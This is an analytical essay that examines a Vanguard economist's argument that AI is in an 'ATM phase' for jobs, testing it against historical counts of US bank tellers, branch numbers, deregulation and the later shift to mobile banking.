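# Is AI's effect on jobs still in its "ATM phase"? The argument by Vanguard's Adam Schickling, examined

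## What the Vanguard column argues

In the summer of 2026 Adam Schickling, an economist at the American investment company Vanguard, published a short column comparing AI's effect on jobs with that of the automated teller machine (ATM), which once seemed certain to put bank tellers out of work. ATMs became widespread in the United States in the 1980s, but by Schickling's account the number of tellers held roughly steady for three decades and fell only after about 2010, when customers began to bank on their phones. Schickling thinks AI is now roughly in its own "ATM phase", in which it does some of the tasks within a job but leaves the surrounding structure of work mostly intact. In a later "mobile banking phase", firms and their customers would rebuild whole processes around the technology, and some occupations would shrink.

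The teller story was already familiar, and David Oks called it "something of a minor parable of the economics profession" in a March 2026 essay on ATMs and the iPhone. Schickling uses both halves of the story, the long stability in teller jobs and the later fall, to judge how far AI's effect on jobs has progressed.

### Publication and authorship

The column first appeared on Vanguard's website on July 22, 2026, with a byline that gives Schickling's title as "Vanguard Senior Economist" (Schickling, 2026). Fortune ran the same text as a commentary on August 8 (Schickling, 2026). Its headline begins "Vanguard Chief Economist" and continues "AI and jobs, still in an ATM phase", and the photo caption also has "chief economist" as his title.

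Vanguard probably did not promote him in those seventeen days. The company had called him a senior economist in *Data show labor market strength despite slower hiring* (2025) and again in March 2026, and other people held the chief economists' posts. Vanguard called Joe Davis its global chief economist in a December 2025 press release, and the Chinese news service 财联社 (Cailianshe) still gave him that title on December 3, 2026, in *AI交易或迎分水岭* (2026). Among the regional chiefs, Jumana Saleheen signed Saleheen and Ferreira (2026) as chief economist for Europe, and Roger Aliaga-Díaz signed Aliaga-Díaz and Hallam (2026), *Implications of rising bond yields*, as chief economist for the Americas, six weeks after the Fortune column. Fortune's label therefore looks like a mistake, though no public correction or statement from Vanguard confirms it.

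The mistake matters a little, because readers may assume a chief economist's column gives the firm's view. According to Drexel LeBow's *Adam Schickling, CFA*, Schickling joined Vanguard in 2012 and has written research on productivity, demographics and labour markets. His more senior colleague Aliaga-Díaz also divides AI's progress into two stages, with heavy investment in infrastructure now and the technology spreading through the economy and raising productivity later. This division is about growth rather than jobs, but it too places most of AI's effects in the future.

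### The five premises

Schickling's argument comes down to five claims, the last of them a conclusion from the other four:

1. Cash machines automated some of tellers' tasks, yet total US teller employment stayed broadly stable from 1980 to 2010.
2. Mobile banking then reduced it.
3. In general, large job losses come from reorganised work and seldom from the automation of isolated tasks.
4. Occupations exposed to AI have not seen widespread declines in employment, layoffs are low, and the slowdown in hiring extends well beyond those occupations.
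5. So AI is nearer the ATM phase than the mobile banking phase, and fears of widespread job loss are "likely overblown".

As part of the first premise, Schickling explains that cash machines let each branch manage with fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Total teller employment is the number of branches multiplied by the tellers in each. To use invented figures, if the machines had cut the tellers at a typical branch by a third, banks would have needed 50% more branches to keep the total the same. A steady total can hide large changes in both numbers, and it lasts only as long as new branches make up for the tellers lost at existing ones. Schickling adds that branch work became more skilled as banks hired more loan officers, credit analysts, personal bankers, and fraud and risk specialists.

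Schickling argues that mobile banking differed from the cash machine because it automated "the entire trip to a bank" rather than a single task. He cites two surveys by the American Bankers Association, an industry body, in which the share of customers who banked mainly at branches fell from 36% in 2007 to 9% in 2025. He also gives some of the credit to the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000, which gave electronic signatures the same legal force as ink ones. Without that, fully digital bank accounts would have been hard to offer.

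The argument depends most on the third premise, because only it connects the history of one American occupation to AI. That premise also has the least support in the column. Schickling presents it as "the lesson" of the teller story and allows an exception for occupations built around a very narrow set of activities, such as telephone switchboard operators. The exception matters more than it first appears, because much of the disagreement about AI and employment is over whether a given office job is more like a teller's or a switchboard operator's.

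The fourth premise combines several findings, and the column gives no reference for any of them. They continue a case Schickling had been making for most of a year. In November 2025, after a series of layoff announcements at white-collar employers, he pointed out that monthly layoffs exceed one million even when workers are scarce (Vanguard, 2025). In March 2026, he described layoffs as subdued despite worries about AI, but acknowledged that job seekers faced "a challenging hiring environment" (Vanguard, 2026).

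The fifth claim contains two conclusions. The first is that AI has so far changed tasks more than it has changed the organisation of work, which employment figures and studies of firms can support or contradict. The second concerns fears of widespread job loss, which has not happened yet.

Schickling supports the second conclusion with a different argument from the first. The word "overblown" appears before the employment evidence, right after the claim that if AI becomes a general-purpose technology (one that, like electricity, spreads through most of the economy and makes further inventions possible), it will lead to products, services and industries that nobody has yet imagined. The reassurance depends on that expectation of new work. The teller history alone is less reassuring, because the ATM phase ended and tellers lost jobs in the phase that followed. Readers who find the comparison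 convincing have some reason to expect a mobile banking phase for AI too, and Schickling's closing paragraph grants that AI "may ultimately transform the labor market".

Schickling's position is still coherent because his claim is about "widespread" job loss, and tellers are a single occupation. He can expect some occupations to shrink and still think the general fear exaggerated. He credits mobile banking with new jobs for cybersecurity analysts, digital product managers, payment-platform engineers and data-platform operators, and he expects a deeper change in how firms work to reshape what workers do "rather than removing them from the equation". (Fortune's version has a subheading that calls large-scale white-collar job loss a "myth", which is much stronger than "likely overblown".) But his view is a forecast about how readily an economy creates new work, and a reader could reject that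 forecast while accepting everything he says about 2026.

### Tasks, occupations and exposure

An occupation is made up of many tasks, which are defined pieces of work such as counting out cash. Automation means a machine takes over a task, while augmentation means technology makes a worker more productive without replacing them. The same tool can do both. Software that drafts a routine letter automates the drafting and augments the clerk, who now has time for something else. Whether the employer then needs as many clerks depends on how much more work there is for them to do, as it did with tellers and branches.

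The AI systems in question are mostly large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. This lets them answer questions, summarise documents and write computer code. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, made them familiar to the public. Developers now also connect them to other software so they can carry out tasks with many steps.

Economists estimate how much such systems might affect an occupation by measuring its "AI exposure", the share of its work that current AI could do or assist. They usually start from a list of tasks. O*NET OnLine, a public database of American occupations, has one for tellers, and the careers page *Tellers* gives a longer extract. The table below takes six tasks from these lists and assigns them invented hours in a 40-hour week, with verdicts that are also illustrative.

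| Teller's task | Hours | Could a language model do it or speed it up? |
|---|---|---|
| Count notes, coins and cheques | 8 | No, this is physical handling |
| Receive deposits and verify the amounts | 10 | Partly: it could read the deposit slip, but not take the cash |
| Cash cheques after verifying signatures and funds | 8 | Partly: it could help with the verifying, but not hand over money |
| Examine cheques for endorsements, dates and bank names | 4 | Yes, if it can read images |
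| Enter transactions into a computer and issue receipts | 6 | Yes, when connected to the bank's software |
| Balance the cash drawer at the end of a shift | 4 | Partly: it could do the sums, but not the counting |

If we count only the two clear cases, 10 of the 40 hours are exposed, or 25%. If we also count half the hours of the three mixed tasks, the figure rises to 21 hours, or just over 52%, although the job is the same. Published measures follow stricter rules, but they also depend on somebody's judgement of what a model can do. The website Singulariki shows the task-by-task ratings from "GPTs are GPTs", a well-known study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. One of the teller's tasks scores zero, meaning that a language model would save little or no time on it.

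The 25% and 52% figures measure exposure to AI and do not forecast how many tellers will lose their jobs. Exposure also does not distinguish automation from augmentation. CNN reported that Vanguard's 2025 study of exposed occupations picked out the roughly 140 with the highest share of working hours spent on tasks that AI could automate, while *AI is creating more work, countering the doomers for now* (Axios, 2025) described the same study as covering tasks that AI could augment or replace.

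Another limit of exposure scores is that they describe the overlap between a technology and today's tasks. A list like the one above, scored for cash machines in 1980, would have flagged tellers as highly exposed because the machines took over the handling of money, yet tellers kept their jobs for thirty years. Mobile banking did much of its damage to those jobs differently. A customer who pays a bill by phone never comes to the counter, so many of the teller's tasks disappear without any machine doing them the way a teller did. Exposure scores are suited to spotting ATM-style change, but much less suited to spotting the kind Schickling considers more dangerous.

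### Three ways of counting jobs

Three kinds of data serve to test claims about employment, and they count different things.

The first is the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), a survey of employers by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* page describes yearly estimates, each dated to May, for about 830 occupations. They count full-time and part-time jobs but leave out the self-employed. The survey is useful for its fine detail by occupation, but getting that detail makes the estimates slow to reflect change. The *Summary Brief Occupational Employment Statistics* (2020) explains that the sample of 1.2 million workplaces is spread over three years in six half-yearly panels, and that each annual estimate combines the newest panel with the previous five. In a plain average of six equal panels, a 10% fall in an occupation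 that appeared only in the newest panel would lower the published figure by less than 2%. The actual estimation is more elaborate, but a sudden drop in, say, the number of law clerks would still take time to appear in full.

The Current Population Survey (CPS) is the monthly household survey that produces the unemployment rate. It counts people, while the OEWS counts jobs, so someone with two jobs appears only once. It also includes the self-employed. The CPS is much more timely than the OEWS and records age as well as occupation, but each month's sample includes few people in any given occupation, so the figures for small groups are volatile.

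CPS results can also differ from the monthly count of jobs on company payrolls, which comes from a separate survey of employers. According to the economist Guy Berger's *BLS Jobs Report Recap (October)* (2026), payrolls grew by a strong 165,000 in October 2026, while unemployment fell by only 0.04 percentage points, to 4.14%. Berger advises treating all such indicators as noisy in the short run. Vanguard adds that fewer employers and households now respond to BLS surveys, which has made the monthly payroll estimates less precise.

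Payroll and similar administrative records avoid the problem of survey non-response because businesses create them in their normal operations. Economists at Stanford use a sample of records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, to follow employment by age and AI exposure. Vanguard uses records from the 401(k) retirement plans it runs for employers. It calculates a net hiring rate by subtracting the workers who leave a plan's employer from those who newly enrol, then dividing by the number of active participants. In *Private canaries*, ADP Research reports on a paper which found that ADP, Vanguard and bank-account data together could help predict the official payroll figures.

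Company records such as Vanguard's 401(k) data are extensive and quickly available, but they cover one firm's customers rather than the whole country. Vanguard acknowledges that its data under-represent face-to-face services, and the adjustments needed to produce a national figure could introduce large errors. Schickling used the 401(k) data to estimate job creation at 58,000 for April 2026, while the official estimate was 115,000.

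Testing the column's fourth premise, that AI-exposed occupations have held up, requires data by occupation, from the OEWS, the CPS or payroll records that include job titles. Vanguard publishes its 401(k) series by age, income and size of employer. Those breakdowns can show that hiring is weak or that few people are leaving their jobs, but not whether AI-exposed occupations have held up.

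## Did cash machines leave the number of bank tellers unchanged?

Schickling's first premise concerns the number of American bank tellers between 1980 and 2010 and how cash machines affected it. Most modern accounts of both go back to James Bessen, an economist at Boston University School of Law, who pieced together the figures on ATMs and tellers and explained why the machines had not eliminated tellers' jobs.

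### Bessen's mechanism

Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, gives figures for the mechanism that Schickling summarises. ATMs took over some of tellers' most common tasks, such as dispensing cash and taking deposits, and Bessen reports that the average urban branch went from 20 tellers in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Banks competing for customers responded to the lower costs by opening more branches, and the number in urban areas rose by 43%.

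Bessen adds that even if banks opened no new branches, they had a reason to keep tellers they no longer needed for counting notes. Once machines handled the cash, the tellers' remaining work was mostly dealing with people. Tellers who knew their customers, especially small-business owners, could solve problems that a machine could not and sell them profitable services.

David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, retold the case a few months later in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015). He connects it to a model in which every step of a process is essential, so improving the last step achieves little if the others are unreliable. When the others become cheap and dependable, the last one becomes more valuable, which is roughly what happened to tellers' conversations with customers when machines took over the cash. Autor also points out that a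 teller who could count money but not build relationships with customers was unlikely to do well in a modern bank.

The two economists disagree about how far the example generalises. Autor warns that it "should not be taken as paradigmatic". Bessen's *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016) suggests that the ATM may be more typical than exceptional, because he found that American occupations that used computers more had grown faster since 1980. The average effect was about 1.7% a year, but it fell to 0.45% once he allowed for the work these occupations took from others in the same industry. Schickling is nearer to Bessen than to Autor, because he draws a general lesson from tellers.

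### How many tellers were there?

Most retellings give the same totals as Autor, 500,000 tellers in 1980 and approximately 550,000 in 2010. Other counts for 1980 differ. Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, adjusted census figures to make occupations comparable from one decade to the next and arrived at 476,233 tellers. Leon (1982), in *Occupational winners and losers*, gives 531,000 from the CPS, the monthly household survey. Counts for the 2000s come from the government's survey of employers, published in *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and *Occupational Employment and Wages, November 2004*.

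| Year | Tellers | Kind of count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 66,944 | Census | Hunt and Hunt |
| 1970 | 265,197 | Census | Hunt and Hunt |
| 1972 | 288,000 | CPS | Leon |
| 1980 | 476,233 | Census | Hunt and Hunt |
| 1980 | 531,000 | CPS | Leon |
| 1982 | 561,000 | CPS | Hunt and Hunt |
| 2002 | 526,750 | Employer survey | *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* |
| 2004 | 573,740 | Employer survey | *Occupational Employment and Wages, November 2004* |
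| 2010 | about 550,000 | Rounded total | Autor |

The two counts for 1980 differ by more than 10%, as much as the whole rise Autor reports over the next thirty years. The number of tellers grew by 15% from 1980 to 2010 if we start from the census figure, but by only 4% if we start from the CPS figure. If we start from the CPS figure for 1982, it fell slightly. Hunt and Hunt ended their annual series in 1982 because a reorganisation of the occupational categories the next year made consistent figures impossible for many jobs. Any comparison between 1980 and 2010 therefore crosses a break in the data, so a small rise or fall is weak evidence of a real change.

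All of these figures count part-time tellers as whole ones. Bessen's 2016 paper instead uses full-time equivalents, which are the total hours tellers worked in a year divided by 2,080 (52 weeks of 40 hours). If the average teller worked 30 hours a week all year, 550,000 tellers would be 412,500 full-time equivalents. Comparing an early headcount with a later full-time equivalent could therefore show a large drop in teller jobs that never happened.

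Bessen reports that the number of full-time-equivalent tellers grew by 2.0% a year after 2000, while the headcounts in the table rose by only about 0.5% a year between 2002 and 2010. Longer hours per teller and differences between the surveys could each explain some of the gap. The year 2000 is also a favourable starting point for showing growth, since Bessen notes that total bank employment had fallen through the 1990s.

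"Broadly stable" is a fair description of the number of tellers from 1980 to 2010, but their share of employment fell because total employment grew faster. Autor's 500,000 tellers were about 0.51% of the 97.6 million people in work in 1980. By 2010 there were 550,000 tellers among some 139 million people in work, or 0.40%. Had tellers kept their 1980 share, there would have been about 710,000. Autor mentions the falling share in a parenthesis, but few retellings repeat it.

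Starting the comparison in 1980 also leaves out the rapid growth of the 1970s. In Leon's figures, the number of tellers rose by 84.4% between 1972 and 1980, while total employment rose by 19.1%. Tellers were one of only four occupations on both her list of those that added the most jobs and her list of those that grew fastest. The teller workforce grew by about 6% a year in the 1970s, according to census figures, and by about 0.3% a year after 1980, according to Autor's figures.

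The ATM is an obvious possible cause of the end of that boom. Craig (1997), in *Where Have All the Tellers Gone?*, reports that Americans made fewer than 10 million ATM transactions in 1975 and 3.5 billion in 1985. There are other possible causes, since Bessen attributes part of the earlier surge in bank employment to deregulation, and a surge of that kind eventually ends. But the fact that teller numbers leveled off after a steep rise is poor evidence that ATMs had no effect on teller jobs.

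### The branch arithmetic

If the number of tellers per branch falls by a third, banks must open 50% more branches to keep the total number of tellers the same. More generally, if tellers per branch fall by a fraction *f*, the number of branches must rise by *f*/(1 − *f*).

Bessen's figures imply that the growth in branches did not fully offset the fall in tellers per branch. Going from 20 tellers per branch to 13 is a drop of 35%, which would take 54% more branches to offset, and he reports 43%. At those rates, 100 branches employing 2,000 tellers become 143 branches employing 1,859, or 7% fewer. Autor's rounded versions, a fall of "more than a third" and a rise of "more than 40 percent", leave the same gap. The gap is wider in Bessen's remarks in Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox*, which start from about 21 tellers per branch. Offsetting that drop would take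 62% more branches, and an increase of 43% leaves the total number of tellers more than 11% lower.

Some of this discrepancy may arise only because the branch figures cover urban areas from the late 1980s, while the national totals include tellers everywhere. A more serious problem is that the figures of 20 and 13 probably count all branch employees, not just tellers. *Recent Trends in the Number and Size of Bank Branches* (Hannan and Hanweck, 2008) reports the same fall in the average urban market over the same years, from about 20 employees per branch to a little over 13, and the same 43% growth in urban branches. Its figures cover all employees of a commercial bank branch, which would include managers and loan officers. The match is so close that Bessen very likely used these numbers, or the same data, and called the employees tellers.

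These numbers are also rough. The business records that Hannan and Hanweck used put each office in a size band, such as 10 to 19 or 20 to 49 employees, so they used the midpoint of each band and left out offices with more than 100 people.

The change in tellers per branch is therefore uncertain, and a crude check suggests the number may have fallen much less. Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015) gives 500,000 tellers for 1985. The employer survey's 573,740 for 2004 is 15% higher. Hannan and Hanweck find that the combined number of commercial bank and savings association branches rose by 12% between 1988 and 2006. Together, these figures would mean that tellers per branch barely changed. The periods differ and a headcount misses any cut in hours, so this is only a reason for doubt. Still, many of the people who left the branches may not have been tellers. Craig describes scanners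 that read cheques and bookkeeping programs that let one person do the work of many.

The 43% should also be read with caution because it covers only commercial banks. Savings associations, which mainly took deposits and made mortgage loans, lost many branches over the same period. When a commercial bank bought one of their branches, the count of commercial bank branches rose even though no new branch had opened. The number of urban branches of both kinds of institution combined grew by only 13% between 1988 and 2006.

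To see how much this could matter, suppose a city had 200 commercial bank branches and 100 savings association branches in 1988 (an invented ratio). Hannan and Hanweck put staff at about 20 in a commercial bank branch and 13 in a savings association branch, which makes 5,300 employees. If commercial branches then grew by 43% and the combined total by 13%, the city would have 286 commercial branches and 53 savings association branches. At the later staffing levels of 13 and 12, they would employ about 4,350 people, or 18% fewer. On these figures, new branches made up for some of the lost staff, but far from all.

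### When cheaper branches save jobs

Bessen's explanation depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. In the simplest case, a machine cuts the labour needed to make each unit of a product by 1%, and the price falls by 1%. Employment then rises if the elasticity is above one and falls if it is below one. If the elasticity is 2, for example, customers buy about 2% more, and employment rises by about 1%. If it is 0.5, they buy about 0.5% more, and employment falls by about 0.5%.

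That rule depends on the strong assumptions that the workers' pay is the whole cost of the product, the machine is free, firms pass the full saving on to customers, and nothing else changes demand. The work also has to stay within the occupation. Bessen gives the counterexample of typesetters, who lost jobs when publishing software let graphic designers lay out pages themselves.

The first assumption doesn't hold for bank branches, so the number of branches would have to respond much more strongly to savings to keep the number of tellers level. Suppose tellers' pay made up 30% of the cost of running a branch. Cutting the number of tellers per branch by a third would then reduce that cost by 10%, before the bank had paid for any machines. To keep the total number of tellers level, that 10% saving would have to lead to 50% more branches.

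A response that large is possible because the relevant demand is the banks' own demand for branches. As Hannan and Hanweck explain, a bank that wants more deposits can offer higher interest or more convenient locations, and cheaper branches make locations the more attractive option. Bessen says the banks' "demand was elastic". The growth in branches supports this claim only to the extent that nothing else caused it.

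Even a high elasticity may not last. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen studied two centuries of American textiles, steel and cars and found that automation at first added jobs, because cheaper goods brought in many new buyers. Once people had most of what they wanted, further automation reduced employment. If bank branches followed the same course, stable teller employment would eventually have ended even without mobile phones.

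### Other reasons to open branches

Deregulation is the main rival explanation for the growth in bank branches. Many American states used to limit the number or location of a bank's branches, and federal law limited branching across state lines. States relaxed their own rules in the 1980s and 1990s, as the economist Timothy Taylor noted in his post on Bessen's findings, *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (Conversable Economist, 2015). The Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 then opened most of the country to interstate branching. Autor credits "a wave of bank deregulation" with encouraging new branches, and Bessen, in remarks quoted by the Acton Institute, says banks wanted more of them partly for that reason.

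Hannan and Hanweck followed more than 2,000 local markets from 1988 to 2004, comparing each market with itself over time and removing the trends that all markets shared. They estimated that urban markets had about 10% more branches, and rural markets about 5% more, than they would have had if their state had not allowed banks to branch freely within its borders. In Illinois, which had been unusually restrictive, the number of banking offices grew by about 66% between 1994 and 2006, compared with 27% for commercial bank offices nationally.

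The 10% estimate is for rules *within* states. The total contribution of deregulation could be larger, because Riegle-Neal affected most of the country within a few years, and a method that removes national trends will miss much of an effect like that. The contribution could also be smaller than it looks in the national figures, since states that had already deregulated by 1988 had less growth left to come.

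Banks also had more customers, with more money. The American population grew by 21% between 1988 and 2005, and real disposable income grew by nearly 66%. Among the urban markets Hannan and Hanweck studied, those with 10% more people had about 7% more branches, and those with 10% more income per person had about 6% more. Applied to national growth, these relationships predict roughly 38% more urban branches, about three times the actual increase of 13%. This calculation is loose, because the estimates come from differences between local markets and may not hold for the whole country. Still, it suggests that banks had plenty of reasons to expand and that something held them back. ATMs may be part of what held them back, since a machine can also replace a branch.

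The same study offers some support for Bessen. Staff per branch fell most in the markets where the number of branches grew fastest, as we would expect if smaller branches were cheaper and banks therefore opened more of them. But Hannan and Hanweck make no claim about cause, and they had no measure of ATMs. They suggest that the newest branches, such as counters in supermarkets, may have been smaller from the start.

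The timing makes it harder to attribute the fall in branch staff to ATMs alone. Staff per urban branch had already fallen from about 20 to 16 by 1994, which is more than half of the total decline. Bessen dates the rapid rollout of ATMs from the mid-1990s, and Autor says their number quadrupled between 1995 and 2010. But according to Craig's figures, Americans were already making 10 billion ATM transactions in 1995, so ATMs were heavily used before most of them were installed.

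### What if there had been no ATMs?

Whether ATMs were harmless depends on how many tellers there would have been without them, which we can't tell from a steady total. Bessen's urban figures allow a rough test. With ATMs, every 100 branches with 2,000 staff became 143 branches with 1,859 staff. At the old level of 20 people per branch, 1,859 staff would be enough for 93 branches. So the machines saved jobs only if banks would otherwise have closed more than 7% of their urban branches.

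Closures on that scale seem unlikely to me, because population and income were rising and states were lifting their restrictions. If the number of branches had grown by 10% without ATMs, those branches would have employed 2,200 people, about 340 more than they actually did. This calculation attributes the whole fall in staff per branch to ATMs, which surely overstates their effect, and it counts all branch employees, not just tellers. Still, it shows how employment could look flat even if there would have been many more jobs without the technology.

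A proper answer would require comparing similar places where ATMs arrived at different times for reasons unrelated to local demand for tellers. Bessen and Autor do not attempt this in their accounts of the teller case. The closest evidence, from Craig, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, covers all bank employees. He found that bank employment peaked at about 1.5 million in 1989 and had fallen by more than 6% by 1996, although jobs elsewhere had recovered from the recession. Demand for banking was still growing, and he estimated that an acquisition reduced employment at the banks involved by only 1% or 2%. By elimination, he attributed the decline to equipment replacing labour.

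Craig's more technical study, *The long-run demand for labor in the banking industry* (1997), found that technological change explained the downturn only at large banks, and that acquisitions explained very little of it anywhere. Morisi's *Commercial banking transformed by computer technology* (1996), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, also linked the loss of banking jobs to technology, but attributed part of it to mergers. Bessen associates the same decline with the savings and loan crisis, in which many American savings associations failed.

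None of this proves that ATMs reduced the number of tellers, since the losses may have been among other bank staff. But economists writing in the middle of what Schickling calls the ATM phase were trying to explain why technology had cut bank employment. Craig also found that between a fifth and a quarter of bank workers left the industry each year, while the industry was shrinking by only about 1% a year. With that much turnover, a bank could reduce its staff by replacing fewer of those who left, so layoffs could have stayed low even as employment fell.

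### How the story spread

Reports that teller numbers had grown despite cash machines were circulating well before Bessen wrote about it. A personal blog post, *Banking Sector Business Model* (2004), quotes an article that counted 539,000 tellers, up from 484,000 in 1985, and said many of them now also sold mortgages and retirement accounts. The opposite view was popular too. In 2011 President Barack Obama cited the ATM as an example of how businesses had learned to manage with fewer workers, and in March 2015 Taylor contrasted that remark with Bessen's data.

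Autor's article brought the case to a wide audience of economists that summer, and the World Economic Forum (2016) published a popular version of Bessen's argument. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also repeated the story. The numbers changed as it spread. An article by the technology trade association CCIA gave Autor's figure of 550,000 tellers in 2010 as "nearly 600,000". Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* describes the 472,000 tellers of 2018 as an increase of more than 10% since 2000, but that is about 10% fewer than the employer survey counted in 2002.

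The story's end date also changed. Bessen and Autor were describing a period that ended around 2010, after which teller jobs fell, but Vice President J. D. Vance applied the story to the present. In March 2025, as The Washington Times (2025) reported, he told a technology conference that more people now worked in financial customer service than when the ATM was created. That category is broader than tellers, and the claim is harder to check. Two months later, he said there were more bank *tellers* today, in an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat for Interesting Times' *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025).

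Vance's claim is false if we count from 1980, as Schickling does. Even Brookings's figure of 472,000 tellers for 2018 is lower than both official counts for 1980, and the number has continued to fall. Vance would have a better case if he started from 1970, when the census found only 265,197 tellers and ATMs had barely arrived. But that comparison would include the hiring boom of the 1970s, most of which happened before Americans used the machines much.

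The commentator Stephen Moore retold the story in Creators' *What Bank ATMs Teach Us About AI* in August 2026, the same month Fortune ran Schickling's column. Schickling's version is more careful than most because it includes the later fall in teller jobs.

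## Did mobile banking cause the fall in teller jobs?

Schickling's second premise is that mobile banking cut teller employment from about 2010. Teller jobs fell from 560,000 in 2010, according to an older Bureau of Labor Statistics table, to 339,200 in 2025, according to the bureau's figure for that year. That is a loss of about 221,000 jobs, or 39%. The starting date and the cause are harder to establish, because tellers were already losing jobs, and customers were already using branches less, before many Americans had a banking app.

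### Tellers and branches since 2007

A count that starts in 2010 misses the first part of the decline. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer survey found 607,960 tellers in May 2007 (*Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*) and 544,150 in May 2011 (*Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*). About a quarter of the teller jobs lost between 2007 and 2025 were gone by May 2011.

The table below compares these totals with the numbers of bank branches and full-time tellers. The full-time figures come from the CPS, through *Employed full time* (2026), a page on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The 2016 total is calculated from a Bureau of Labor Statistics forecast that teller jobs would fall by 41,800, or 8.3%, over the following decade.

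| Year | All tellers | Full-time tellers | Insured bank branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 607,960 | 342,000 | |
| 2009 | | 317,000 | 99,550 |
| 2010 | 560,000 | 332,000 | |
| 2011 | 544,150 | 283,000 | |
| 2014 | | 284,000 | 94,725 |
| 2016 | about 504,000 | 235,000 | |
| 2020 | 423,570 | 225,000 | |
| 2022 | | 164,000 | |
| 2023 | 340,820 | 163,000 | |
| 2025 | 339,200 | 183,000 | over 76,000 |

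The full-time series makes the decline look steeper, with 332,000 tellers in 2010, 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022. These numbers are correct, and those for 2010 and 2022 match the Bureau of Labor Statistics' original tables. But the series leaves out part-time tellers, and 2022 was close to the low point. By 2025 the full-time count had recovered to 183,000, which was 45% below its 2010 level, compared with about 50% below in 2022. The small household sample probably explains odd movements such as the jump from 209,000 in 2017 to 240,000 in 2018.

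The number of US bank branches peaked at 99,550 in 2009 and fell to 94,725 by June 2014, according to The Financial Brand's *FDIC Bank Branch Report Ignores Impact of Digital Channel Shift*. Both figures come from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits. In June 2025 the FDIC counted more than 76,000, about 24% below the peak. NCRC's *Bank Branch Closures Slow, But Shifting Demographics Cloud the Picture* gives a lower 2025 figure of 73,649, so the exact size of the fall depends on what counts as a branch.

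Branch closures can't explain the whole loss, because the number of tellers fell by 39% and the number of branches by only 24%. There were about 5.6 tellers for every insured branch around 2010 and about 4.5 in 2025. These ratios are a little too high, because credit unions also employ tellers and the FDIC does not count their offices. If staffing per branch had stayed the same, closures would have left roughly 428,000 tellers. By this estimate, closures account for about 132,000 of the lost jobs, and having fewer tellers per branch accounts for the other 88,000 or so.

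Thinner staffing could also result from mobile banking, since a branch with fewer visitors needs fewer people at the counter. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics offers a second explanation, at least for the coming decade. It expects video kiosks to let one teller serve customers at several locations, and "enhanced ATMs" to take over tasks such as issuing debit cards and detecting counterfeit notes. ATMs are thus still automating tellers' tasks well into what Schickling calls the mobile banking phase, and the bureau expects this to reduce employment.

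The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 294,500 teller jobs in 2035, a further fall of 13%, but its past forecasts for this occupation have been poor and always too high. Before smartphones spread, it expected the number of tellers to grow by 13% in ten years, from 608,000 in 2006 to about 687,000. In 2010 it forecast 567,300 tellers for 2020, although it already noted that online and mobile banking would keep customers away from the teller window. The May 2020 survey found 25% fewer than forecast. The 2016 forecast implied about 462,000 tellers in 2026, and the actual number was already far lower in 2025. The projected 13% decline may also prove too optimistic, though the total has barely moved since 2023.

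### How an app replaces the visit

A typical trip to the bank combined several errands, and phones removed them one at a time. Customers could ask a teller for their balance, but an app now shows them the same figure from the bank's records. To move money between accounts, they used to fill in a slip for the teller to type up. Now they enter the details themselves, and the bank's software checks that the money is there. To deposit a cheque, they photograph both sides, software reads the account details and the amount, and the bank uses the picture to collect the money.

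The remaining reason to go to the bank is cash, and payment cards had been making those trips less frequent for years. Cards also replaced cheques, which people had to deposit. Gerdes, writing for the Federal Reserve, reports that electronic payments, mostly by card and automated bank transfer, overtook cheques in 2003 and were more than twice as numerous by 2006. The shift was already far along before the first iPhone went on sale, and phone payments later continued it.

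Mobile banking affects tellers more than a list of automated tasks would suggest. In Bessen's account, teller jobs survived the cash machine because tellers' conversations with customers became more valuable. But a teller can only have that conversation, and sell a mortgage or savings account, if the customer comes in to do something else. When the customer makes a routine deposit through an app instead, the teller also loses the chance to do the work that the app can't do.

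Customers could do most of this without a phone, since bank websites let them check balances and move money in the 1990s. The phone was always within reach, and its camera made it easy to deposit a cheque from home. Despite these differences, mobile banking was more an extension of web banking than a separate event.

### The two laws

Schickling is right that the E-SIGN Act, the 2000 law on electronic signatures, helped banks open accounts online. A bank could sign up a customer who never visited a branch, as long as the customer agreed to receive the required documents electronically.

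The Act does much less for cheques, because its general rule excludes the parts of the Uniform Commercial Code (the standard body of state commercial law) that govern them. The law that mattered for photographed cheques was the Check Clearing for the 21st Century Act of 2003, or Check 21, which Schickling does not mention.

Before Check 21 took effect in October 2004, a bank that received a cheque generally had to send the original to the paying bank, unless the two had agreed otherwise. Lorries and aircraft carried cheques around the country every night. Check 21 created the "substitute check", a printed image of a cheque with the same legal standing as the original. A bank could now scan a cheque, keep the paper and send the image. If the paying bank insisted on paper, somebody near that bank could print a substitute.

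Banks soon exchanged images directly and rarely needed the printouts. It then mattered little whether an image came from a clerk's scanner or a customer's phone. American banks began to offer phone deposits in 2009. Check 21 did not require them to offer this service, but without the law they would still have needed the paper checks.

Neither law could have caused the fall in teller jobs by itself, because the number of tellers rose after both, from 526,750 in 2002 to about 608,000 in 2006. The laws support Schickling's wider point that institutions often need to change before a technology can reorganise work. The delay can be long, as nine years passed between E-SIGN and the first phone deposits.

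### Who stopped using branches, and when

Schickling says that 36% of customers mainly used branches in 2007 and 9% did in 2025. Both figures are accurate, and they come from similar survey questions. The 2007 survey asked people which banking method they used most often, according to Electronic Payments International's *banking channels in the US*. The American Bankers Association's *National Survey* (2025) also asked for the most-used method, but specifically for managing bank accounts in the past year.

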